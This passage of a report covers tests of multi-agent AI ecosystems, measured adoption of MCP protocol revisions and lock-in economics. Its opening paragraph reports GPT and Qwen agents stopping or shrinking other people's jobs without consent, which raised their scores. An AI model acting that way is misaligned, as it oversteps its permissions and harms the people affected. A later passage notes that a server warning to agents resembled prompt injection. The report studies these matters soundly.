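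The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A test that measured only total value would therefore have counted the interference as an improvement, even though the people whose jobs were stopped would presumably have objected.

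Letting agents message each other did not always help either. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for teams that could. Both kinds of team could read shared notes about the patients. Clearer booking instructions raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent, so poor group results are sometimes easy to correct once noticed.

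The most useful finding for protocol designers comes from group orders for food and travel in which one person had made a special request. The ordering agent was sent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had the message in its context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers then repeated failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these repeats met the request, compared with 46 per cent without the check. Such a check belongs in the shared platform, where it works with any company's agent.

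Paliskara and colleagues used AI models to write the scenarios and to judge whether agents had consent, and they did not compare those judgments with human ones. But they computed the main scores directly from logs. Expense is a bigger limit. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Few researchers can afford to do that many times, and larger groups of agents usually cost more.

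### Large populations

Some effects come from the number of agents and their similarity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose every day between two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were likely to follow the tip, about 96 per cent of the agents took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

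With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Few switched, and the imbalance lasted for all 100 rounds of the longer runs. All 50 agents ran on the same model and gave similar reasons for staying put, so hardly any followed the tip to switch. Staying would have made sense for each agent if the others had followed the tip.

Groups of people who received the same messages stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Agents from two other model families reacted to the warning in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

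*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related problem in groups of nine agents choosing between two services that could together complete eight jobs. The groups left less capacity unused when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, even though the numbers carried no information about the services.

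Similarity among agents is a realistic concern because three companies supply most of them. Suppose a registry warned every purchasing agent that a certain pump manufacturer was likely to be busy. The agents might all avoid it, overloading its competitors and leaving its factory idle. Testing one purchasing agent, or ten from different providers, could easily miss this.

Such results are also hard to calculate from the behaviour of smaller or simpler groups. Ezaki and colleagues tried to predict what would happen if only some agents received the warning, by averaging the behaviour of groups in which all or none did. With 5 of 20 agents warned, they predicted an imbalance of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 0.5, but measured 0.14 when they ran the experiment.

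The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its result than to run it step by step. If agent ecosystems are partly irreducible, people can learn some outcomes only by running the system.

Some things about them are still predictable. The travel-time formula gives the exact travel time for any split between the roads, so a run is needed only to find the split itself. That run can take place in a simulation if the simulation is close enough to the real economy.

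*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about where to run such a test. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies by origin and boundary. An emergent economy develops as companies adopt agents for their own purposes, whereas people build an intentional one deliberately. If the boundary is permeable, events in the sandbox affect the ordinary economy and vice versa, while an impermeable boundary prevents this.

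Magentic Marketplace was intentional, and it was impermeable because no real restaurant could gain or lose from it. In an emergent economy with a fully permeable boundary, agents take part in ordinary trade. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading toward this kind of economy by default. They suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed sandbox first.

A separated trial market would lie in between. Twenty manufacturers and fifty suppliers might let their agents trade real pumps for six months, using credits that the operator exchanges for money up to a monthly limit. (Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate currency for agents as one form of partial insulation.) The agents would deal with each other repeatedly, so the operator could see whether suppliers began competing on speed or prices gradually rose. Companies that received the wrong pumps would complain,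 which simulated customers do only if a researcher has thought of it. The operator could also send every agent the same warning and see how similarly they reacted.

The limit would matter if something went badly wrong. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which researchers have linked to automated trading, American share prices collapsed faster than people could react. In a similar collapse, participants in the pump trial could lose at most the credits they were allowed to exchange and any pumps that had already left the warehouse.

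A tighter boundary makes such a trial safer but less informative. Fraudsters have little reason to attack a market with little money in it, and a trial with seventy companies cannot show how seventy thousand would behave. Tomašev and colleagues consider a fully sealed sandbox useless as an economy, because agents must eventually deal with people and ordinary businesses. They also point out that no single party controls how permeable the boundary is. For example, two companies in the pump trial that liked each other's agents could start settling orders outside it.

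The experiments above took place in artificial settings, so it is unclear how well their results apply to real markets. The best check on a simulation is to compare its predictions with a live market, and pricing software offers the closest parallel. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews simulations in which independent programs kept prices above the competitive level. It also cites real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

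The agreement between the two is encouraging, but it is not a successful forecast, because the best-known of those simulations appeared in 2020, after the stations had started using the software. Pricing programs also do only one thing, while agents that search, bargain and interpret each other's messages have many more ways to behave differently outside a laboratory.

### Slow effects on people and institutions

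Some effects depend on people changing their habits or losing their positions, so a six-month trial is too short to produce them, however many agents take part. Inequality may be one such effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A slightly better price hardly matters on one order of pumps, but if large manufacturers can afford better agents and get such prices on every order for ten years, some smaller competitors may not survive.

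Hadfield and Koh raise a similar concern about prices. In a large market, purchasing agents' mistakes distort prices little as long as the mistakes are independent and go equally in both directions. But if many agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if someone manipulates the agents, prices may no longer reflect what buyers want. A supplier might then expand a factory to meet demand that comes mostly from a quirk in one company's model.

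Institutions may have to change as well. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of crime developed for humans can explain harmful behaviour that arises between agents, and how policing would have to adapt. He distinguishes between behaviour that merely departs from expectations and behaviour that breaks a rule or a criminal law, and suggests that the first may reveal weaknesses before they lead to the second. The article reports no measurements, but this distinction could help with early detection. For example, if two suppliers' agents always quote the same price within a second of each other, someone should investigate, even without proof of a cartel.

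The usual way to detect slow effects is to spend several years comparing companies that adopt agents at different times. The comparison gets weaker as adoption spreads, because fewer companies remain without agents. The companies may also depend on their agents by the time the results are in, and Collingridge's account of early ignorance fits this situation best. Policy writers call the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more the "evidence dilemma".

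One inexpensive step is to record current conditions before deploying agents. A manufacturer could note how many suppliers its buyers contact, what they pay, how long disputes last and how many employees can place an order without an agent. Those figures would be hard to reconstruct five years later.

### What to test and what to watch

The table gives a procedure for someone deciding whether to open a market like the pump trial or approve a standard for one.

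| Effect | Test before launch | Watch after launch | Sign that the test misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in one component | Call every server without credentials. Check that the safe setting is the default. | The share of live servers that require a login, and changes to tool descriptions after approval | The testers could reach only the servers that let them in. |
| Small groups | Have agents with different owners bid against each other and share a budget. Vary the model, the task and the size of the group. | How often agents take the first offer, act before reading a message or leave a known fault to others | Models change places from one task to another, or the total improves while some users lose out. |
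| Large populations | Run many agents on one model, then on a mixture. Send them all the same message. | Orders concentrating on one supplier, sudden price movements, and who bears the delays | Rewording a message or adding a few agents changes the outcome. |
| Slow effects | Record prices, disputes and staff skills before the agents arrive. | The same figures every year, in companies with and without agents | So many companies have adopted agents that there is no one left to compare them with. |

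The component tests should come first, because they take few resources and because a known flaw needs repair more than further study. Group tests should use the models that participants will run. Anyone who sends messages to all agents at once, such as a registry operator, should test the exact wording. In the road experiment, one rephrasing of the warning still locked the agents onto one road, while another gave a milder result, with an average trip of 83 minutes.

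Before launch, the operator should also write down what each test predicts for the live market. Suppose purchasing agents took the first offer in 20 per cent of trial purchases, but take it in 60 per cent three months after launch. The trial evidently left out something important, so its other predictions deserve less trust too. A provider may have replaced its model since the trial, or suppliers may have reworded their agent cards without telling anyone. The operator can check by repeating the trial with the current models and cards. If the result is still 20 per cent, the difference probably comes from how the live market works.

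## Measuring how hard an agent standard has become to change

Two companies testing an identity field between themselves could change it in an afternoon, but if 5,000 suppliers in a live pump market relied on it, someone would have to reach them all to change it.

An analyst can measure Collingridge's control cost and response time by splitting them into four quantities: how many independent parties must act, how long they take, what each one pays, and how long the old and new arrangements have to run side by side. MCP is the best case to practise on. Its maintainers made a large breaking change on 28 July 2026, and researchers have since counted who followed. (After a breaking change, software written for the old version no longer works with the new one unless someone alters it.)

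### What the July 2026 revision broke

Under the old version, before a supplier's agent could check pump stock, its client (the software that makes calls for the model) had to send an "initialize" request. In this exchange, the client and server agreed on a protocol version and listed the features they supported. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. The identifier tied the client to the copy of the server program that had issued it, which was awkward for busy services because they run many identical copies.

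The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol removed its opening handshake and sessions. Each request now carries a version number and a list of the client's features, so any copy of the server can answer it. In the release notes' example, a search that used to need a session identifier is now a single self-contained message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Caitie McCaffrey, a core maintainer who works at Microsoft, explained the reasons for the change to Arcade, which makes tools for agents. Across Microsoft's servers, 40 to 50 per cent of protocol messages were overhead from opening sessions, and about 90 per cent of uses did not need what sessions provided. Client makers had also implemented sessions differently, so a server that relied on them could work with one client and fail with another. Microsoft could learn this only by running many servers for real customers, so the evidence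 for the change came from the same growth that made the change harder.

On release day, the official announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), put monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building servers and clients, at close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads greatly overstate the number of developers, since automated systems often fetch the same kit again each time they build a program. But if the amount of software using the protocol grew as fast as downloads, the same change in January would have disrupted perhaps a quarter as much software.

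Arcade explains that a client and a server cannot work together if one supports only the November 2025 version and the other supports only the July 2026 version. Either can avoid the problem by supporting both versions. The full list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), contains nine major ones, including a new way for a server to request missing information from the user in the middle of a call. Some of the minor changes, such as a new number for the "resource not found" error, can also break programs.

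### How many parties have to act

The number of listed servers that the revision would affect was rising steeply when the maintainers made it. The official MCP registry grew more than fivefold in three months, from 3,510 servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July, the day of the revision (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). It listed 24,135 in August (Afsar, 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*). By 24 October it held 49,562 records, of which 31,326 were current entries for servers that agents could reach over the web (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*).

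Several registry entries can belong to the same party. Wang and colleagues found only 685 separate domains in a random sample of 1,000 web-reachable entries, and 110 of the entries were on one hosting platform. Domains are also an imperfect guide to ownership, because a platform hosts many unrelated customers and one company can own several domains. How hard a standard is to change depends on who can make the change. A platform that can update the software beneath its customers' servers may convert a hundred of them in a day, but if each customer has to edit code, converting the same servers takes a hundred separate decisions.

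It helps to count each layer separately. A small group of maintainers controls the MCP specification, and four main SDKs supported the new version on release day. The next layer is developers of frameworks built on those SDKs, followed by tens of thousands of server owners and at least several hundred client makers. A few people near the top can spare the others a lot of work. For example, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation shows that a single setting in the TypeScript SDK determines whether a server built for the new version still accepts old clients.

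The count also depends on whether servers are weighted by use. Claude's directory lists just over 950 MCP servers, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day. Large providers announced support for the new version within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. A count weighted by traffic would therefore probably show much faster adoption than a count of registry entries. The weighted count is more useful for judging the typical tool call, but anyone who wants to switch off the old version without cutting off its remaining users needs the count of entries.

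### How far servers had moved after four months

Wang and colleagues contacted their 1,000 servers on 24 October and again on 24 November, about three and four months after the revision. They sent each server one request in the new style and one in the old, without logging in or using any tools. They used the same addresses both times and recorded failures instead of replacing the servers that failed.

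| What the server answered | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Demand for a login, version unknown | 292 | 275 |
| Nothing, server unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Something else | 42 | 57 |

Of the servers whose version the researchers could observe, 79.7 per cent answered only the old version in October and 72.9 per cent in November. The 95 per cent intervals, which treat each domain as a unit because servers under one domain often change together, run from 68.5 to 87.0 per cent for October and from 59.2 to 82.4 per cent for November. Even at the lowest of these figures, a client without the old handshake would fail with most of the servers whose version is visible.

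Some of the fall came from a fault at one host in November, which hid 47 servers, 46 of which had been legacy-only. Without that host, the October share would have been 78.1 per cent, so the fault accounts for nearly a quarter of the apparent progress.

Following individual servers gives a cleaner measure. Of 422 servers that supported only the old version in October and were still observable in November, 27 (6.4 per cent) had added the new version. None had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain.

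Even the count of 27 may be too high. In October, 17 of those servers, including all 16 under that domain, responded to the new-style request by requiring a login, so they may already have supported the new version behind it. Of the 386 servers whose October response was clear, only 10 (2.6 per cent) added the new version.

The old handshake covers four earlier versions, so client makers who support it are supporting all four. Of the 523 servers that still accepted it in November, 338 offered the November 2025 version when the researchers asked for it. The other 185 offered an older version, including 17 that offered the original from November 2024.

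Wang and colleagues report one earlier count, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli. About four weeks after the revision, 3 of 188 servers from a random panel of 400 supported the new version. That is 1.6 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent in October and 27.1 per cent in November. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two studies used different samples and methods. The registry's membership had also changed. Of the 991 entries in the later panel with an available history, 581 first appeared after Sunkavalli's count.

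Many of those newcomers did not support the new version, even though they joined the registry at least a month after its release. In October, 499 of the 1,000 servers were legacy-only. Even if the other 501 were all newcomers, at least 80 of the 581 newcomers must have been legacy-only. Only 127 servers in the whole panel showed any sign of the new version, so at most 22 per cent of the newcomers did. Anyone could calculate the exact figures from the data that Wang and colleagues have published. Some newcomers may be older programs that their owners listed late. Others probably came from developers who copied an old example or had not updated their SDK.

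### From one month's conversions to a half-life

If a fixed fraction r of the remaining legacy-only servers adds the new version each month, the fraction left after t months is (1 − r)^t. Half have converted when

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

With r = 27/422, this gives 10.5 months, so half of October's legacy-only servers would have added the new version by early September 2027. The answer depends heavily on which servers the calculation includes.

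| Basis | Monthly rate | Time for half to convert |
|---|---|---|
| All 422 servers | 6.4% | 10.5 months |
| Without the largest domain (11 of 406) | 2.7% | 25 months |
| Only servers with a clear October answer (10 of 386) | 2.6% | 26 months |
| Top of the 95% interval | 16.4% | 4 months |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.6% | 43 months |

The range from 4 to 43 months is so wide because one operator accounts for most of the conversions. The November figure would have been about 25 months if that operator had waited until December, and much shorter if two other large operators had moved in November. For planning, 25 months seems a safer guess than 10.5, since a client maker cannot count on an operator that large converting every month.

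Half is also a lenient target. A client maker might keep the old handshake until only 10 per cent of the servers it can observe are legacy-only. Starting from November's 72.9 per cent, and ignoring arrivals and departures, reaching that level would take about 30 months at the 6.4 per cent rate, or six years at the 2.7 per cent rate.

All these figures assume a constant rate, and there is good reason to doubt it. Bharti found that 11.9 per cent of registry entries had changed within 30 days. At a constant rate, about 31 per cent would have changed after 89 days, but only 19.1 per cent had. The 89-day figure rests on fewer and more heavily overlapping groups of servers. Change slowed because it was concentrated in a small share of servers. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes.

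Adding a protocol version is different from editing a registry entry, but it probably also depends on how attentive the server's owner is. If so, attentive owners will convert first, a larger share of the remaining servers will belong to people who have forgotten about them, and the second half of the servers will take longer to convert than the first.

MCP's specification sets no date for retiring the old versions, so a server owner who does nothing loses little for now. If a major client set a date for dropping the old handshake, many owners would probably convert within weeks. Wang and colleagues plan a third round for about 24 December 2026, which should at least show whether another large operator has switched.

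Servers also disappear. Of the 499 legacy-only servers in October, the researchers could not observe 77 in November, including 46 on the faulty host. The other 31 slightly outnumber the 27 that converted. If those 31 never return, the number of October's legacy-only servers still in service halves in about five months instead of 10.5. Some will return, since a few servers that were unobservable in October were back in November. But MCP servers commonly disappear quickly, as Padilla's July audit also found.

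When servers running the old version disappear, that version becomes rarer even though no one has migrated. A supplier whose agent relied on one of those servers for freight quotes still has to find another.

New servers can offset this decline in legacy-only servers. Imagine a registry with 1,000 legacy-only servers, of which 64 convert and 70 disappear in a month. If 300 new servers arrive and half of them support only the old version, the registry ends the month with 1,016 legacy-only servers. Growth this fast is plausible, because more than half of the October panel had been in the registry for about two months or less. While a registry grows this fast, the version that new servers start with matters more than how quickly old ones convert.

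### What each party pays

The work needed to migrate varies much more than the server counts indicate. Sam Morrow, who runs GitHub's MCP server and is also an MCP maintainer, told Arcade that the migration consisted mostly of deleting code and that he had found "nothing but wins". By then, GitHub had served more than 100,000 requests on the new version. Nordic APIs, a publication about programming interfaces, says the new version is easier to build than the old one for someone starting from scratch, but warns that developers who have already written a lot of code around sessions face a lot of work.

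Framework authors have more work, because they have to serve both groups. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, the mcp-use team describes migrating its framework for building MCP software. When a server needs more information from the user, it now sends the client some saved state. The client returns that state with its next attempt, which may reach a different copy of the server. The developers had to protect the state against tampering, test retries across several copies of the server, and plan for new clients that connect to old servers. But they also told MCP's maintainers that the new SDK helped them cut the size of their package by about 83 per cent.

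Supporting two versions takes ongoing work. Large companies that use MCP described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt" at a meeting in New York in March 2026, according to *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, a draft by MCP maintainer Delimarsky (2026).

A rough total would be

C = N × m + K × u × T

where N parties each spend m on migrating, and K parties each spend u a month on supporting both versions for T months. As an invented example, let 10,000 server owners spend two days each, and 300 client makers half a day a month for 30 months. That comes to 20,000 days of migration and 4,500 of upkeep. If the overlap lasts six years instead, upkeep rises to 10,800 days. Real values of m and u would have to come from a survey that includes small server owners. Most of the public accounts come from companies that were pleased with the change, and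 someone who gave up halfway is unlikely to appear in a launch announcement.

The total also doesn't show who has to do the work. Two days of work is little for a software company, but it may be enough to make a hobbyist abandon a server that other people's agents rely on.

### Two changes made on the same day

On 26 March 2025, MCP's maintainers published a revision with two changes that later fared very differently. They added batching, which let a client put several requests in one message. They also replaced HTTP+SSE, the original method of connecting to a server over the web, with Streamable HTTP. Under HTTP+SSE, the server sent its answers through a connection that stayed open, while the client sent its requests to a separate address. Streamable HTTP needs only one address.

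The Model Context Protocol supported batching for 84 days. Its maintainers removed the feature in the revision of 18 June 2025 without announcing the removal in advance (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

HTTP+SSE proved much more durable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 341 clients between July and September 2025 and found that 57 per cent relied on SSE connections. Keboola, a data company, told its users in *SSE Transport Deprecation* that it would accept such connections until 1 April 2026. Atlassian, which makes project management software, kept its old address available until 30 June 2026, 15 months after the replacement for HTTP+SSE appeared. In August 2026, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found 308 that still declared the old method.

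Kraishan's scanner flagged a serious security weakness in 44 per cent of those 308 servers, compared with 12 per cent of servers using Streamable HTTP. Hand checks confirmed only a little over half of all the scanner's findings, so both percentages are probably too high. The gap still suggests that a long overlap leaves clients connecting to the servers that receive the least maintenance.

Atlassian's experience also shows how hard it can be to reach the people who must act. The company posted its *HTTP+SSE Deprecation Notice* on its forum, and its server began adding a warning to the results it returned to agents, with a request that they pass it on to their users. In April 2026, Paul Harder, a customer whose agent had flagged the warning as suspicious, objected that it looked exactly like an attack in which outside text gives an agent instructions. Atlassian had already updated the ready-made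 connector in Claude, but customers with custom connectors had to check their own.

The two changes probably went so differently because programs lost more by falling behind on one than on the other. A client without batching could still send its requests one at a time, whereas a client that knew only HTTP+SSE lost its connection as soon as a server switched HTTP+SSE off. Age does not explain the difference, since HTTP+SSE was only four months old when the maintainers replaced it. Usage figures would help test this explanation, but Delimarsky notes that MCP has no shared system for collecting them. The removal of batching may have broken more programs than anyone recorded.

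A2A made a similar breaking change in March 2026, when version 1.0 renamed its methods and changed how programs label the parts of a message. The task status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", for instance, so software that looked for the old word would miss it. The SDKs include a mode for communicating with older software, but they were not all released at the same time. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the JavaScript SDK reached a stable 1.0 release on 22 July, four months after the specification was final. For companies that build on that SDK, the migration period began only in July.

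| Change | What a program loses if nobody updates it | How far the change has got |
|---|---|---|
| MCP drops batching, June 2025 | The ability to bundle requests | Gone from the standard after 84 days, with remaining use unknown |
| MCP replaces HTTP+SSE, March 2025 | Its connection, once the other side drops the old method | 308 scanned servers still declared the old method after 17 months |
| A2A 1.0, March 2026 | The ability to read new messages, unless the other side has a compatibility mode | 61% of 421 listed providers have agent cards that conform |
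| MCP drops the handshake, July 2026 | Its connection to anything that speaks only the new version | 27% of observable servers spoke the new version after four months |

The A2A figure is not directly comparable, because publishing a correct agent card is easier than running an agent that handles the new messages. A2A also has far fewer public agents to convert.

Changes that break nothing can spread slowly too. The March 2025 revision of MCP also added optional labels for tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". In August 2026, Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that people install on their own computers, and found that 58.8 per cent of tools lacked optional safety labels. On a hand-picked list of servers, the figure was 41.5 per cent, so anyone who measures adoption from popular or recommended servers will overestimate it. An optional identity field in A2A could also spread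 slowly, and buyers could not rely on it if most suppliers left it blank.

### Parts that change every day

Some parts of the ecosystem change often. In August 2026, Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or web address. The typical first change came on the day of publication.

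In 40.6 per cent of the 8,900, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases, a server kept its name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record individual tools' descriptions, so its data does not show changes to them.

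Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one version, which is why they seem to conflict with Bharti's finding that three quarters of servers never changed. The servers that changed make up 21 per cent of the whole registry, which is close to Bharti's result.

On the four quantities, a tool description looks very easy to correct, but hardly anyone except its owner can use that flexibility. The owner can rewrite it in minutes, at almost no cost, and the old text need not stay in use. Suppose a freight company rewords a tool from "quote a delivery" to "arrange a delivery", and the supplier's agent starts booking lorries when it only needed a price. The freight company can fix this at once if it hears about it. But the response time is long, because the supplier may need weeks to find out why the lorries came when no protocol changed and nobody announced the new wording.

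No one can easily steer thousands of such changes in one direction, either. If the registry's operators wanted every server to state whether its tools spend money, they would depend on thousands of owners to add that statement, much as MCP's maintainers depended on them when they removed the handshake. The operators could at least watch for changes. In a registry of roughly 19,000 servers, Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in July, few enough to check automatically or even by hand. Checking only the servers that had changed most in the past would not work well. When limited to rechecking 5 per cent of servers, that method caught only about 10 per cent of those whose descriptions changed, partly because about half of the changes were on servers new to the registry.

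A measure of entrenchment therefore needs to record both who can decide on a change and who must carry it out. A small group decided to remove MCP's handshake, but tens of thousands of owners have to carry out the change. Each owner decides on and makes changes to their own tool descriptions, so these change quickly but in no common direction. Changes are easiest to steer when one party can decide and act for many others, as Atlassian did for customers who used the ready-made connector. This probably also happened with the 16 servers under a single domain that gained the new version of MCP.

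## Tracing the dependencies that make later change harder or easier

Four months after the July 2026 version of MCP came out, most of the servers whose version researchers could observe still responded only to the old version, even though AI coding agents do this kind of update well and were cheap and easy to get when the new version was released.

Agents can ease Collingridge's dilemma or worsen it, depending on what has become entrenched. They make it much easier to change something that one owner can alter and test alone, but they help far less when other parties must also change or accept a new legal responsibility. The more work agents take over, the harder it becomes for people to do without them.

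### How technologies get locked in

Economists call a market locked in when people keep choosing a technology mainly because others chose it earlier. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that this can happen when each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, and that the winning technology may not be the better one.

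A small version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppliers choose one at a time between two incompatible formats, A and B, for an identity field. Half of them prefer A for reasons of their own, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A supplier gains 9 points from using the format it prefers, plus 2 points for each earlier adopter of the format it picks. A supplier that prefers B therefore compares:

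Value of A = 2 × (adopters of A)

Value of B = 9 + 2 × (adopters of B)

While neither format is more than four adopters ahead, every supplier follows its own preference, and the lead drifts at random. Once A is five ahead, its larger following is worth 10 points, which outweighs the 9, so every later supplier picks A. On average, one format reaches that lead after 25 suppliers. Each has an even chance of winning, and nobody could predict the winner from the suppliers' preferences.

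Reversing the result takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 point would persuade the next supplier that prefers B to choose it. When A is 100 ahead, the same supplier would need more than 191 points. Arthur (1983) warned in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that by then small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, while large ones can drive out the winner.

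Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that people often know more than this and act on it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once enough people use it. If everyone shares in the later gains, people who expect a large market will choose B from the start. If early adopters miss those gains, an owner of B can pay them to join. With 100 adopters expected, a monopoly owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while an owner of A could spend only 1,450.

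Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three situations that people tend to lump together. An early choice may last without being any worse than the alternative. It may turn out to be worse in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may have known of a better option that was available to them and still not chosen it. They regard only the last as a market failure, and they think it requires unusual conditions. Their main case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of arriving.

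Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker for agent protocols, because nobody owns MCP or A2A, so nobody could recover the money spent on early adopters. It also doesn't address most of Collingridge's concern, because a choice that was reasonable at the time can still be hard to undo. MCP's missing login comes closer to the kind of failure they consider unusual, since the protocol's developers knew of the danger when few servers existed.

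### Code and message formats

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents will greatly weaken lock-in. Companies have kept their systems apart partly because connecting them took so much work, and partly because customers who cannot take their data elsewhere tend to stay. An agent can read the descriptions of two formats, infer which fields correspond and write code to convert between them. If a service offers no interface for programs, the agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best success rate rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.2 per cent.

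In the model above, easy translation between formats would shrink the advantage of choosing the popular one. If that advantage fell from 2 points per earlier adopter to 0.2, a format would need a lead of 46 to lock in the market, and reaching that lead would take about 2,100 suppliers on average instead of 25. People would have much longer to find out which format was better.

Agents can also rebuild whole programs. Some hobbyists decompile video games, reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. This used to be slow and very difficult, but in October 2026 one of their communities closed because AI had made the work too easy, as Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

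Unlike most programmers, people who decompile games can compile the reconstructed code and have a computer compare the result with the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match. A purchasing system has no such check. If one format has a field for "delivery date" and another has "ship date", an agent may treat them as the same, and the pumps will arrive late even though the messages are valid. Marro and Torr concede that agents can invent correspondences between fields or drop important ones, and so corrupt data without anyone noticing.

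Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory on this difference. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but the time and attention of qualified people limit how much of the result anyone can check. They predict that companies will be tempted to use unchecked work because they profit from it while others bear part of the risk. The theory explains why agents would change game code faster than purchasing rules, although it rests on a model rather than measurements.

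Studies of ordinary software development show a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, by 140 per cent when developers also used interactive agents, and by 180 per cent when they added autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

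Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists usually use with such a figure, if both kinds of effort start out equally important and people do no more than before, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent.

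A shared protocol would be hard to change even if labour were free. Suppose a supplier's coding agent rewrites its server overnight, but 300 customers' agents still send messages in the old format. The supplier has to support both formats until the last important customer has moved. AI reduces the work of migrating and maintaining two versions, but how long both are needed depends on what other companies decide. The slow move to MCP's July version suggests that the price of labour was not the main obstacle.

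Railways had a similar problem with track width, or gauge. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. A company that relaid only its own track could therefore end up worse off, however cheaply it did the work.

Translation lets a supplier update without waiting for its customers, but it gives those customers less reason to update. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) showed that the availability of converters can make a market's outcome worse. According to *The Economics of Networks*, one reason is that some buyers choose the inferior technology with a converter. Farrell and Saloner add that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly.

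*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that rival firms will agree to provide cheap converters unless the benefits of a large network are very great. Agents that write their own converters should make it harder for any firm to charge for one. This probably means that fewer MCP connections fail and the old version survives longer.

Coding agents can also spread old formats. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested whether models completing a program would use functions that library maintainers had already marked for removal. The models did so in 70 to 90 per cent of cases when the surrounding code was written in the old style, compared with 9 to 18 per cent when it had been updated. They had learned from years of old examples and had no indication that the functions were out of date. Today's agents can look up current documentation, which should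 help them recognise outdated functions, but a developer who asks an agent to extend an old MCP server may still get more code written for the old version of the protocol.

### Models

A company that hosts a model can change it for all its users at once, which is faster than any protocol maintainer can act. If every purchasing agent on that model avoided the same supplier, much as the agents in the road experiment crowded onto one road, the company could correct the model without asking thousands of manufacturers to do anything.

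Some customers prefer a fixed, dated version of a model so that their results stay the same. The provider eventually retires that version, and every request to it then fails. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 per cent of these moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

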